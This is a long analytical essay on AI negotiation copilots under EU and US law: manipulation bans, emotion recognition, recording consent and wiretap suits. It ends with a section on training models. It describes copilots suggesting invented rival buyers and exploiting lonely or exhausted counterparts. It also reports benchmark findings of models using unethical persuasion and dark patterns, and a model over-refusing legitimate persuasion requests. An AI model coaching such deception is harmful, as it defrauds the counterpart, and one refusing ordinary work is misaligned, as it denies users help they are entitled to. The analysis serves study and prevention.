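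National authorities enforce the directive, usually through orders and fines. Since 2022, consumers have also had a right to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. Some countries go further, such as France, which also applies its ban on misleading practices to dealings between businesses.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace this directive but keep its main rules, including the existing blacklist. Some of the changes could affect copilots:

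- **Vulnerability.** Authorities could treat a consumer as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance that impairs their judgement, as well as because of age or disability. Sibony and colleagues welcome this. But the circumstance would have to be grave, and Domínguez de Olazábal points out that ordinary exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to pressure.
- **Personalized prices.** A trader couldn't use profiling to set a price in a way that is likely to harm someone the trader knows, with reasonable certainty, to be a minor or vulnerable. This might cover a dealer whose copilot labels a buyer as desperate and suggests charging more. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable.
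- **AI agents.** New rules would cover software that can make decisions and act with legal effect for a consumer, as Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains. A copilot that only suggests what to say doesn't do this.

In the US, the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in commerce, including spoken ones. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their decision. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

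The unfairness test can cover conduct that involves no lie. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. The FTC has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial. If a copilot gets an extra $400 out of each of 10,000 lonely buyers, they lose $4 million in total. The company would reply that each buyer could have refused the price. The FTC's best answer is that people can't guard against a technique they don't know about.

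The FTC can order a company to stop and in some cases obtain money for customers. Buyers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, which could help the accountancy firm. Its telemarketing rules may also help, because since 2024 they have banned false statements in sales calls to businesses. However, they were written for telephone sales campaigns and may not cover a single video call.

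### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that specifically bans manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting certain vulnerabilities. Both bind providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them professionally. If a salesperson uses a copilot at work, the deployer is normally the employer.

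The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divides each ban into conditions that must all be met. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Both bans require someone to have sold, supplied or used an AI system. That is easy to show for a copilot, but the other conditions are harder to show.

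#### The technique

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work without the person's awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and they often exploit biases or the person's situation. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

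A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if no human intended the manipulation. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. The earbud that suggests asking a lonely buyer about their weekend could therefore meet this condition even if neither the seller nor the engineers knew why the question worked.

The Commission accepts that a fact invented by a language model may not count as a deceptive technique if the company warned users about the problem and built in reasonable safeguards. A copilot that wrongly tells a salesperson that a rival charges $400 for phone support might be covered. The rule against fabrication in the published Cluely prompt would help a company argue this, but the instruction to write generic examples about the user's past would not.

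#### Persuasion or manipulation

The Act doesn't ban lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, persuasion is done openly, uses accurate information and respects people's ability to decide for themselves. It can appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation is usually hidden and leads people to decisions they might not have made if they had fully understood the influence.

In an example close to a sales call, the Commission says that a company persuades when it openly analyses customers' emotions to give them better support, but manipulates when it secretly infers their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This is similar to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence, and it suggests that the Commission would object to a seller who stops conceding because software detected tension in the buyer's voice. But for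 the Commission, manipulation also includes influence that people notice but can't resist, which Susser and colleagues would call coercion.

The Commission also describes persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, and manipulation as often benefiting the manipulator at the other person's expense. This part of its distinction fits bargaining poorly, because in a negotiation about price alone, even an honest seller who cites real market prices gains at the buyer's expense.

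#### The effect on the decision

Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must also significantly distort the person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. A slightly friendlier tone probably couldn't do this, but an invented rival could, for example by frightening a buyer into skipping a mechanic's inspection.

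The authorities would normally consider an average member of the affected group. When a system tailors its influence to one person, the Commission allows them to consider that person instead. This could be important for copilots, because a line written for a particular buyer may work on that buyer even if it fails on most others.

#### Significant harm

This condition probably excludes most bad deals. Financial harm counts, and the authorities can consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victim is. Overpaying by $500 for a truck is unlikely to qualify, but an older person's loss of their savings would.

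A company could use the same trick on thousands of people, and the number affected is also relevant under the AI Act. But the European Commission adds that the effect on each individual should be "material and significant". Ten thousand overcharges of $400 might therefore fall outside the Act, even though the FTC could treat them as one substantial injury.

#### Vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The system must still materially distort the person's behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm, but no one has to show that it impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

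If the buyer who has lost track of the figures is 85, and age is part of the reason, a copilot that suggests closing the deal at that moment might be exploiting a vulnerability due to age. Loneliness alone wouldn't count, because the Commission says anyone can experience it, though exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Needing a truck by Friday doesn't put the buyer in a vulnerable social or economic group.

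Debt and temporary unemployment can count as economic situations. Suppose a recruiter's copilot detects that an applicant is out of work and suggests offering $5,000 a year less. The lost pay could amount to significant harm over several years. But if the applicant understands the offer and accepts it because they have no better option, it is hard to say that the AI distorted the decision. The objection would be that the employer took unfair advantage of the applicant, as in Wertheimer's account of exploitation.

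#### Does the counterpart have to deal with the AI?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act doesn't require the victim to be the AI system's user. This matters for copilots because they communicate only with their users, whereas in many of the European Commission's examples, a chatbot or another AI system deals with the victim directly. The Commission interprets "use" broadly enough to include building an AI system into a company's services. One of its examples is an algorithm that picks out poor people for advertisements for predatory loans, though they may never interact with the algorithm.

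A copilot company could reply that its system only made a suggestion, which the seller was free to ignore, and that the seller was the one who lied to the buyer. This argument is reasonable when a user chooses among several suggestions and rewrites one, but much weaker when the user reads the line aloud word for word, as sellers often did with the 2019 coach.

The broader reading seems better. Otherwise a company could escape the Act's ban on a chatbot by hiring someone to read the chatbot's messages to customers over the phone. But a court might decide differently, especially if the user had a real choice about what to say.

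It is also unclear how the Act applies when the victim is a business. The Commission says the bans protect natural persons, meaning human beings. The office manager is a natural person, but the firm pays the higher price. Harm only to the firm's finances may not count.

#### Private users and penalties

The Act doesn't impose duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Someone selling their own truck would normally be exempt, while someone who regularly sells trucks for profit would not. An employee who uses a copilot to ask for a raise is harder to classify, because the Commission treats occupational activity as professional. The Commission also says the exemption shouldn't cover crime, so a private seller who commits fraud might lose it. The Act still binds the copilot's provider in all these cases.

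Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. They became enforceable on 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. A buyer can complain to the authorities, but Article 5 doesn't entitle the buyer to any money back.

### Contract law

Private sales and most business deals fall mainly under contract law rather than these statutes. Contract law binds and protects both parties, whether or not either is a consumer. The details vary by country and by US state, and the descriptions below follow the general American rules.

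#### Misrepresentation

A false statement of fact can make a contract voidable, meaning the person who heard it can cancel the deal. The statement must be either fraudulent or important enough to matter to a reasonable person, and that person must have relied on it with good reason. If the statement was fraudulent, the person who relied on it can often claim damages instead. French and German law also let victims of deliberate deceit cancel a contract.

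American courts have allowed lawsuits over invented rival offers. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a Massachusetts tenant said that a landlord had invented a rival offer of $10,000 a year to get the tenant to pay that much. Older decisions had treated such statements as ordinary sales talk, but the court let the case go ahead. In *Beavers v. Lamplighters Realty* (1976), an Oklahoma court sided with a man who had raised his offer for a house after an agent told him that another buyer was on the way.

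Saying "I can't go lower" is usually safer for the seller because courts expect buyers to doubt it. Silence is safer still, since bargainers generally have no duty to reveal what they know. But a seller who tells a half-truth, such as answering only part of a question about a car's transmission, may be liable.

A statement can be fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false or presents it as certain without knowing whether it is true. A salesperson who reads out a copilot's claim about a rival's fees without checking it risks committing the second kind of fraud. This part of the law is close to Klenk's idea that manipulation is careless influence.

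#### Undue influence

Undue influence, which makes a contract voidable, normally means unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's control or has good reason to trust them. Strangers negotiating over a truck seldom have that kind of relationship.

California courts have also applied the doctrine of undue influence to extreme pressure. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a teacher had just been arrested and questioned and hadn't slept for about 40 hours. Two school officials came to his apartment and urged him to resign at once, and the court let him try to undo the resignation. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time or place, a demand to finish immediately, and claims that there was no time to consult anyone. A copilot that detects the other party's exhaustion and tells its user to close now could help produce several of these signs. A single such suggestion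 on an ordinary sales call probably wouldn't amount to undue influence.

#### Unconscionability

A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, or change its terms. Courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and terms that greatly favour one side. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court found it unconscionable to charge a couple on welfare $900, plus credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300.

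The buyer who pays $13,500 for a $10,750 truck because of a Friday deadline understands the price and pays about 26% more than the truck is worth, well short of three times its value. Courts are even less willing to help companies, which they expect to look after themselves. Unconscionability therefore provides little protection against a seller who uses a copilot to estimate the buyer's limit accurately and then asks for slightly less.

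### The same lie from three people

Suppose a copilot tells a truck dealer to say that somebody else is coming at five with cash. This is false, but the buyer believes it and pays $11,250 instead of $10,750. In a second case, a private owner tells the same lie about the same truck. In a third, a company is buying parts for $200,000. Its copilot suggests inventing a rival supplier that charges 5% less, and the real supplier cuts its price by $10,000.

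| Rule | Truck dealer | Private owner | Company buying parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU unfair-practices directive | Very likely illegal | Doesn't apply, as the seller isn't a trader | Doesn't apply, as the victim is a business |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Doesn't cover the spoken lie | Might bind a marketplace whose own copilot suggested it | Doesn't cover the spoken lie |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Keeps the directive's ban | Wouldn't apply | Wouldn't apply |
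| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Unlikely, as the harm is small | Unlikely, and only the copilot's provider is bound | Doubtful, as the loss falls on a company |
| FTC Act | Probably deceptive | Very unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply |
| California's dark-pattern definition | Doesn't cover speech | Doesn't cover speech | Doesn't cover speech |
| Misrepresentation | Buyer has a good claim | Buyer has a good claim | Supplier has a claim if it had good reason to believe the lie |

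The table assumes that each law applies in the place where the lie was told. Even so, only the dealer has much to fear from a regulator. The private owner's victim may have an equally good legal claim but would have to go to court over $500. The supplier has more money at stake, but a judge might ask why an experienced company didn't request a copy of the rival's quote.

If the dealer follows a suggestion to befriend a lonely buyer instead of lying, there is no misrepresentation claim, and the case under the EU directive is much weaker. The FTC's unfairness test might apply if the dealer used the technique on many people. A private owner who did the same would almost certainly face no legal consequences. This is manipulation under all three philosophical accounts, but it is usually legal unless it also involves deception, strong pressure or serious harm.

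The company that makes the copilot is harder to hold liable than its user. Contract law gives the buyer a claim against the seller, and the EU's unfair-practices rules mainly cover traders dealing with consumers. The AI Act binds the maker directly but requires significant harm. In the US, the FTC can pursue companies that supply others with the means to deceive. In 2024 it used this approach against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce detailed fake customer reviews, but it set aside the resulting order at the end of 2025.

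But copilots may make some of these lies easier to prove. When a seller invents a rival buyer without help, it is usually the buyer's word against the seller's. A copilot may keep a transcript of the call and a copy of its suggestions. If the buyer sues and the court orders the seller to hand over these records, the buyer could use them to show that the software suggested mentioning another buyer and that the seller repeated the line a few seconds later.

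## European and American law on recording people and reading their emotions

Using a copilot can be illegal even if it never suggests a lie, because it listens to somebody who may not know it is there. The EU AI Act has special rules for software that reads emotions, and older privacy laws in Europe and the United States restrict listening and recording.

### What counts as emotion recognition

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data, which comes from technical processing of their physical or behavioural characteristics. In its February 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the European Commission includes data from faces, voices, gestures, heartbeats and typing rhythm, but not written text. Software is therefore an emotion recognition system if it infers from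 the office manager's tone of voice that the manager is anxious, but not if it infers this from the words "we're running out of time", which is sentiment analysis.

Because the definition includes intentions, it covers a copilot that infers from a buyer's voice that the buyer is ready to sign, even if it never names an emotion. The Commission says that software that detects an angry attitude is also covered, so calling the result an "attitude" doesn't exempt a system.

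The definition leaves out physical states such as pain and tiredness. The Commission treats general monitoring of employees' stress as emotion recognition, though a vendor might argue that stress is a physical state too. The definition also leaves out detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the detection is used to infer an emotion. A copilot could display "voice raised" and let the salesperson guess why. But if the vendor trains salespeople to take that as a sign that the buyer is angry, this exclusion probably no longer applies.

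Newer software makes it harder to separate words from voice. Some transcripts note sighs and long pauses, and some language models process the sound directly. If such a model labels a buyer hesitant, even its developer may not know whether the words or the tone produced that label. Product names don't reliably show whether a tool analyzes the voice. Fisher (2026) warns in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* that a tool sold as "sentiment analysis" may still infer anger or stress from it.

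### The ban at work

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers that use them. The European Commission's main reasons are that the technology is intrusive and often unreliable, and that workers and students have little power to object to it.

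The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer. This interpretation covers contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, so an employer can't use a copilot that infers an applicant's emotions from their voice during pay talks.

The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an employee with autism, for example, but not to look for signs of burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not property, and neither exception covers saving money on salaries.

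The ban also protects the copilot's own user. A sales copilot that tells the salesperson "You sound nervous" has inferred an employee's emotion at work. The Commission allows this only for the employee's personal training, and only if the results never reach the personnel department or affect the employee's job. Fisher notes that a single product often analyses both sides of a call, so an employer that buys one to infer customers' emotions could illegally infer its staff's as well.

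### Whose workplace counts

The Commission says that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't stop a call centre from tracking its customers' emotions. That is clear enough when the customer is at home, but less so when the person being analysed is also at work, like the office manager in the software example or a supplier's employee whose voice a purchasing manager's copilot analyses.

The wording gives some support for applying the ban to both. The Commission's description of a workplace depends on where the person is working, not on who is using the software. Recital 44 of the Act, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX GmbH, refers to detecting emotions "in situations related to the workplace". The Commission exempts systems that pick up employees' emotions incidentally, such as those of security guards in a stadium crowd, but the purchasing manager's copilot analyses the supplier's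 employee on purpose.

The reason for the ban suggests the opposite reading, because lawmakers were worried about employers' power over workers, and a purchasing manager can't fire the supplier's employee. If the ban covered everyone who happened to be working, it would rule out emotion recognition in nearly all sales calls between businesses. The Commission would probably have mentioned such a large effect, but its examples of banned uses all involve employers or schools.

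The narrower reading therefore seems more likely, but only a court can settle the question. Until then, a company that reads emotions from business customers' voices risks the much higher fines for banned practices. A similar problem arises when an employee uses a copilot to read the boss's emotions, since the boss is at work but has more power than the employee.

### High-risk systems and the delay

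Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban is "high-risk" under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses of AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes call-centre software that judges customers' feelings from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices. It also includes a watch that monitors its wearer's mood, even if nobody else sees the result.

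This classification applies even if the salesperson makes the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The law exempts systems that do minor tasks, such as preparatory work, but never systems that profile individuals. Judging a particular customer's emotions probably counts as profiling.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and check that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them. The systems must also have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, although the Act sets no minimum figure. This requirement could be hard for voice readers to meet, because many perform poorly on natural speech. Businesses that use high-risk systems to help make decisions about people must tell those people. This rule might cover a copilot that helps decide what price to offer.

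None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Even then, the duties won't apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of that system, so copilot companies have a reason to launch emotion-reading features before December 2027. The exemption may not last long, because companies often update AI products and an update could be a significant design change.

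### Telling the counterpart

Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of emotion recognition systems, such as a salesperson's employer, to inform everyone exposed to the system that it is operating. Lawmakers did not postpone this duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the deployer can give the notice in writing, aloud, with a standard icon, or in some combination of these. The notice must be easy to spot and understand, and separate from other information, so a line in the terms of use isn't enough. It must come no later than the person's first exposure, which on a sales call means before the software starts analysing the counterpart's voice. The duty also applies if a company analyses recordings afterwards.

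Under the AI Act, a salesperson could give notice by saying only, "We use software that reads emotions from your voice." The manager wouldn't learn that the software also recommends when to stop lowering the price. This is a serious weakness, because the experiments on disclosure suggest that learning an AI's goal can matter much more than learning that an AI is involved.

Article 50(3) doesn't require the counterpart's consent either. A manager who dislikes the software can ask the salesperson to turn it off, but the article doesn't require the salesperson to do so. A deployer that fails to give notice can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

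If the copilot analyses only words, Article 50(3) doesn't apply. That leaves Article 50(1), which requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission doesn't count it as direct interaction when customer-service staff use AI tools to help them communicate. A copilot is almost exactly this kind of tool, so Article 50(1) normally gives the counterpart no right to know about it.

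The same guidelines are much stricter about AI agents that negotiate by themselves, which must disclose that they are AIs and whom they represent. If the software company replaced its salesperson with an agent, the manager would have to be told, but Article 50 would require no notice if the salesperson read out the same AI's suggestions.

The Commission says, however, that companies shouldn't escape the duty just by giving a human the chance to intervene. In services that mix human and AI replies, people must be told which replies came from the AI unless a human, as the main person in the conversation, has "properly reviewed" and sent them. An employee in a text chat who sends every suggestion without reading it probably hasn't met this condition.

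Speech is harder to classify. In Corti and Gillespie's experiment, a graduate student spoke the words a chatbot chose without reviewing any of them. The listeners were still talking to a person, so the general rule on assistance tools may apply. But a regulator could reasonably argue that the student served only to deliver the chatbot's words. Most copilot users have more freedom to choose what they say, although a salesperson with three seconds to answer may not use it.

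### Five cases

The table applies the AI Act to five conversations in the EU. In all but the third, the copilot analyses the counterpart's voice or face.

| Conversation | What the Act and guidelines settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's copilot reads an applicant's voice in pay talks | The workplace ban applies, and telling the applicant doesn't change that | Very little, although the ban on applicants comes from the Commission's reading and not the article's own words |
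| A call-centre agent sees an alert about a customer's vocal stress | This is legal if the customer gets a notice, and high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Whether the ban applies to a customer who is calling from work |
| The same tool analyses only the transcript | This isn't emotion recognition, and Article 50 requires no notice | Whether notes about sighs or pauses would change the answer |
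| A private buyer's smart glasses read a car dealer's face | The buyer has no duty to tell the dealer if the use is purely personal, but the provider still has duties | Where personal use ends, and whether the dealer's workplace matters |
| A purchasing manager's copilot reads a supplier's employee | If the use is legal, the employee must get a notice, and high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Whether the workplace ban applies |

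The second and third cases may look identical to the agent, who sees "customer stressed" on the screen in both. The transcript tool may even be more accurate, since adding audio made one model worse at judging emotions in dialogue from *Friends*. The rules on emotion recognition still don't cover the transcript tool. Customers control their words better than their tone, but that matters little if they don't know about the software.

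In the fourth case, the exemption for personal use covers the buyer, as it does someone selling their own truck. A freelance photographer who wants a car for both work and holidays would be harder to classify.

If the dealer wore the same glasses, the dealer's business would have to tell the buyer. This difference is reasonable, because a dealer negotiates every day and most private buyers do so only once every few years. But the exemption doesn't depend on who is weaker, so it would also cover an experienced negotiator who buys a car for their own use from a nervous trainee.

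The company that makes the glasses does not get this exemption and will have to meet the high-risk requirements if it sells them for reading emotions. It could also break the workplace ban if it advertised them as a way for managers to read their staff's emotions.

### European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. It covers a copilot that analyses only words, because a recording or transcript of an identifiable person is personal data. The company using the copilot needs a legal basis, such as the counterpart's consent or a business interest that the counterpart's interests don't outweigh. It must also say why it is collecting the data. The GDPR may therefore give the office manager a right to learn about processing that the AI Act allows the salesperson to keep quiet about. But the company may put the explanation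 in a privacy notice that the manager never reads.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, but it defines the term more narrowly than the AI Act does. The European Commission points out that the GDPR's definition covers only data that can identify a particular person, while the AI Act's has no such condition. A copilot that recognises returning customers by their voices would normally need their explicit consent. One that only judges whether a voice sounds tense usually wouldn't, unless it revealed something else that the GDPR specially protects, such as a health condition.

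Breaking the ordinary rules can still be costly. In 2022, Hungary's data-protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (more than €600,000) over software that analysed customers' emotions in recorded service calls. The bank used the results to help decide which dissatisfied customers to call back. It hadn't properly told customers about the analysis or given them an effective way to object.

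The GDPR doesn't apply to people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. It is unclear whether this exemption covers the buyer with smart glasses. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a man's home security camera fell outside the exemption because it also filmed the public street. But EU privacy regulators accept that a tourist can film a holiday and show the video to friends. Like the tourist, the buyer has a personal reason for using the glasses, but the buyer is analysing a stranger to gain an advantage over them. Even if the buyer is exempt, the GDPR still applies to a company that processes the recording for the buyer.

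National laws can be even stricter. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech is a crime, even if the person recording is part of the conversation. It is less clear whether software makes a recording if it transcribes speech and immediately deletes the sound.

### Recording consent in the United States

US federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party consents, and the person recording can be that party. It doesn't allow recording in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong, such as blackmail. Most states have a similar rule, but roughly a dozen, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent, though details and exceptions differ.

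A salesperson who records a call may have to follow the law of the customer's state rather than their own. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), a brokerage's staff in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California. Georgia required only one party's consent, but California's Supreme Court applied California's stricter law. A company that sells nationwide may find it easiest to ask everyone for consent.

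California's main recording law protects confidential conversations, meaning those in which a party reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. A separate rule protects calls involving a mobile or cordless phone even if they aren't confidential. Victims can claim $5,000 per violation without proving they lost money, so a company that illegally recorded 10,000 calls could owe $50 million.

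These rules also apply to private individuals. The buyer with smart glasses might have no duties under the EU AI Act but could be liable in California for secretly recording a conversation in the dealer's private office. The dealer would have a weaker claim if the conversation took place on an open showroom floor, where other customers could overhear it.

### Californian lawsuits over AI that listens

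Even if a copilot company could avoid these laws by never saving the sound, it might still fall under California's wiretapping law, which bars outsiders from reading or learning the contents of a call in transit without everyone's consent. People taking part in the call aren't outsiders, but there is a dispute over whether the company that runs the software is one.

In one view, the software is just a tool, like a tape recorder that belongs to its user. A federal judge took this view in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a case about software that recorded what visitors did on a website. The judge noted that the software company hadn't used the data for its own purposes.

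*Ambriz v. Google* involves a tool much closer to a copilot. Customers who had phoned companies including Verizon said Google's software listened to their calls, transcribed them and suggested replies to the human agents. In February 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that Google could count as an outsider if it could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, even if it hadn't done so.

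Another federal judge used similar reasoning in August 2025 in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, about an AI system that took pizza orders by phone. Both judges let the lawsuits continue without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. In June 2025, California's Senate passed a bill that would exempt recording for commercial business purposes, but the state Assembly hadn't voted on it by the end of that year.

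The test in *Ambriz* could create serious problems for copilots that send calls to a company's servers, because the company can usually use the data for other purposes. A copilot that runs entirely on the user's device would be safer, since no outside company receives the conversation. The user would still need everyone's consent to keep a recording of a confidential call.

The usual announcement that a call "may be recorded for quality purposes" may not cover live AI assistance. A customer who hears it and stays on the line has probably agreed to be recorded, but it is less clear that they have agreed to let another company's AI listen and advise the salesperson during the call.

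### American rules on reading voices

The United States has no general federal law like the EU's rules on emotion recognition, but some older laws on lie detection could apply to copilots. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include voice stress analysers, on employees and applicants. If an applicant says that another company has offered $90,000, and the employer's copilot flags this as probably a bluff based on the applicant's voice, the employer may have broken the law. If the copilot only labels the applicant's voice as anxious, the law probably doesn't apply, because that isn't a judgement about honesty.

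California's rule is broader because it isn't limited to employers. Without a person's prior written consent, nobody may analyse the stress in their voice to determine whether they are telling the truth. A car dealer in California would therefore need a buyer's written consent before using a copilot to check from the buyer's voice whether $10,000 is really their limit.

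## Training a model to refuse exploitative coaching

Befriending a lonely buyer so that she bargains less is usually legal. But many copilots run on language models from a few large developers, and those developers can train their models not to suggest this tactic. The hard part is preventing exploitative coaching without causing over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests, such as help with asking for a raise.

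### The rules in force in late 2026

Anthropic has a constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, and a usage policy, which binds its customers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the people Claude acts for from everyone else in a conversation. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. This would suit a copilot, because Claude could help a truck seller get a high price from a buyer.

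The constitution's honesty standard is strict, but it covers only what Claude asserts. Claude couldn't invent a rival buyer if it were bargaining with the buyer directly, but the standard doesn't apply when it writes the same claim for the seller to make. Claude should then weigh the likely harm against the benefits, considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

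Some of these considerations favour the seller. Askell and colleagues treat harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else chooses to cause with its help, and a $500 loss is modest. But they also hold Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested. A copilot volunteers most of its suggestions, so the model would often invent a rival without the seller asking for one.

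The constitution protects users more firmly than the people they negotiate with. It lists things Claude should do for users by default, whatever a company's instructions are, including never manipulating them against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. It has no similar list for people on the other side of a negotiation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* protects counterparts more directly. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, bans products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their decisions. The wording resembles Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act but doesn't require significant harm, so a lie that costs a truck buyer $500 could break Anthropic's rule without breaking the Act.

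The policy on emotion recognition is also broader than EU law, because it isn't limited to workplaces or to data from voices and faces. It bars customers from using Claude to infer people's emotions except for medical or safety reasons, or when people have agreed to the analysis. A copilot that uses Claude to infer from a transcript that a buyer is lonely would therefore seem to need the buyer's agreement.

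If an employer uses Claude's recommendations to set someone's pay, a qualified person must review them and the employer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. The employer may therefore have to notify a job applicant even if the copilot analyses only words, although Article 50 of the AI Act normally requires no notice in that case. The duty seems to fall only on the employer, who is usually the stronger party, because an employee who uses a copilot to ask for a raise isn't setting anyone's pay.

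OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025), protect counterparts less. They include a general commitment not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation, but the specific rule covers only political views. In one example, a user wants a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor. The model should decline and offer to write a persuasive letter that doesn't target John personally. The political rule wouldn't apply if the user wanted to exploit the same insecurities to buy John's truck cheaply.

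A separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour might cover an invented rival, since that can be fraud, but probably not false friendliness. OpenAI leaves scams mostly to its usage policies and system-level measures, on the grounds that the harm depends on how people use the model's output afterwards. That reason is weaker for a copilot, because it receives the live conversation, which often shows exactly how the user will use a suggestion. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies bars customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in August 2026, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* include none on manipulation.

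Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is about harms much larger than one truck buyer's $500. Since September 2025 it has included harmful manipulation among the capabilities that could require extra safeguards. This covers models that could systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

### Whether models refuse

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents, so reading them isn't enough to know what a copilot will suggest. Two sets of tests from 2025 come closest to measuring that.

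PersuSafety, by Liu and colleagues, gives models unethical persuasion tasks and simulates the conversations that follow. The researchers tested eight models on six kinds of task and looked for 15 unethical strategies. Most models failed to recognise some harmful tasks and used unethical strategies when they went ahead. Akbulut and colleagues note that the tests also cover how outside pressure affects refusals. This matters for a sales copilot because its instructions may constantly pressure the model to close the deal.

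DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues, has 660 prompts designed to reveal dark patterns in a chatbot's behaviour, such as flattering users, trying to keep them talking, and quietly changing the meaning of a text they wanted reworded. On average, 48% of responses contained dark patterns, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are out of date. The benchmark also measures only how models treat their users. A copilot could get a perfect score and still suggest that the user invent a rival, because that would deceive the other negotiator rather than the user.

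Refusing more often isn't necessarily better. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 already altered to refuse less. When they instructed it to make texts more persuasive, it still gave answers such as "I can't help with this kind of request." People have good reasons to want a more persuasive text, such as when they apply for a job. The model seems to have refused because of the word "persuasive," regardless of whether anyone would be misled.

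### Teaching the difference

A better model would notice the facts that make a tactic honest or dishonest. Developers already have most of the tools to train one, but nobody appears to have tested the combination proposed here on a negotiation copilot.

#### Writing the rule

Training on written principles is well established. Anthropic uses its constitution to create synthetic training data and to rank responses, as Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported. A rule for copilots could read:

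> Help the user get the best deal they can honestly get. Don't suggest false statements of fact, or tactics that depend on the counterpart being confused, exhausted or lonely.

This rule allows the seller to hold firm because the buyer needs a truck by Friday. It doesn't allow the seller to invent a rival or rush the closing when the buyer has lost track of the figures. The rule doesn't settle whether the copilot should help with ordinary bluffs. The copilot could refrain from proposing bluffs but help users word one about their own limit. That fits the higher standard that Anthropic applies to unrequested behaviour.

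The training material should also explain the reasons for the rule. Askell and colleagues warn that teaching a model one narrow behaviour can affect it broadly. A model that always recommends professional help, even when this doesn't help, might learn to protect itself at the expense of users. Likewise, a model that learns never to mention other buyers might become evasive about prices, deadlines and anything else that could cause trouble.

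#### Paired conversations

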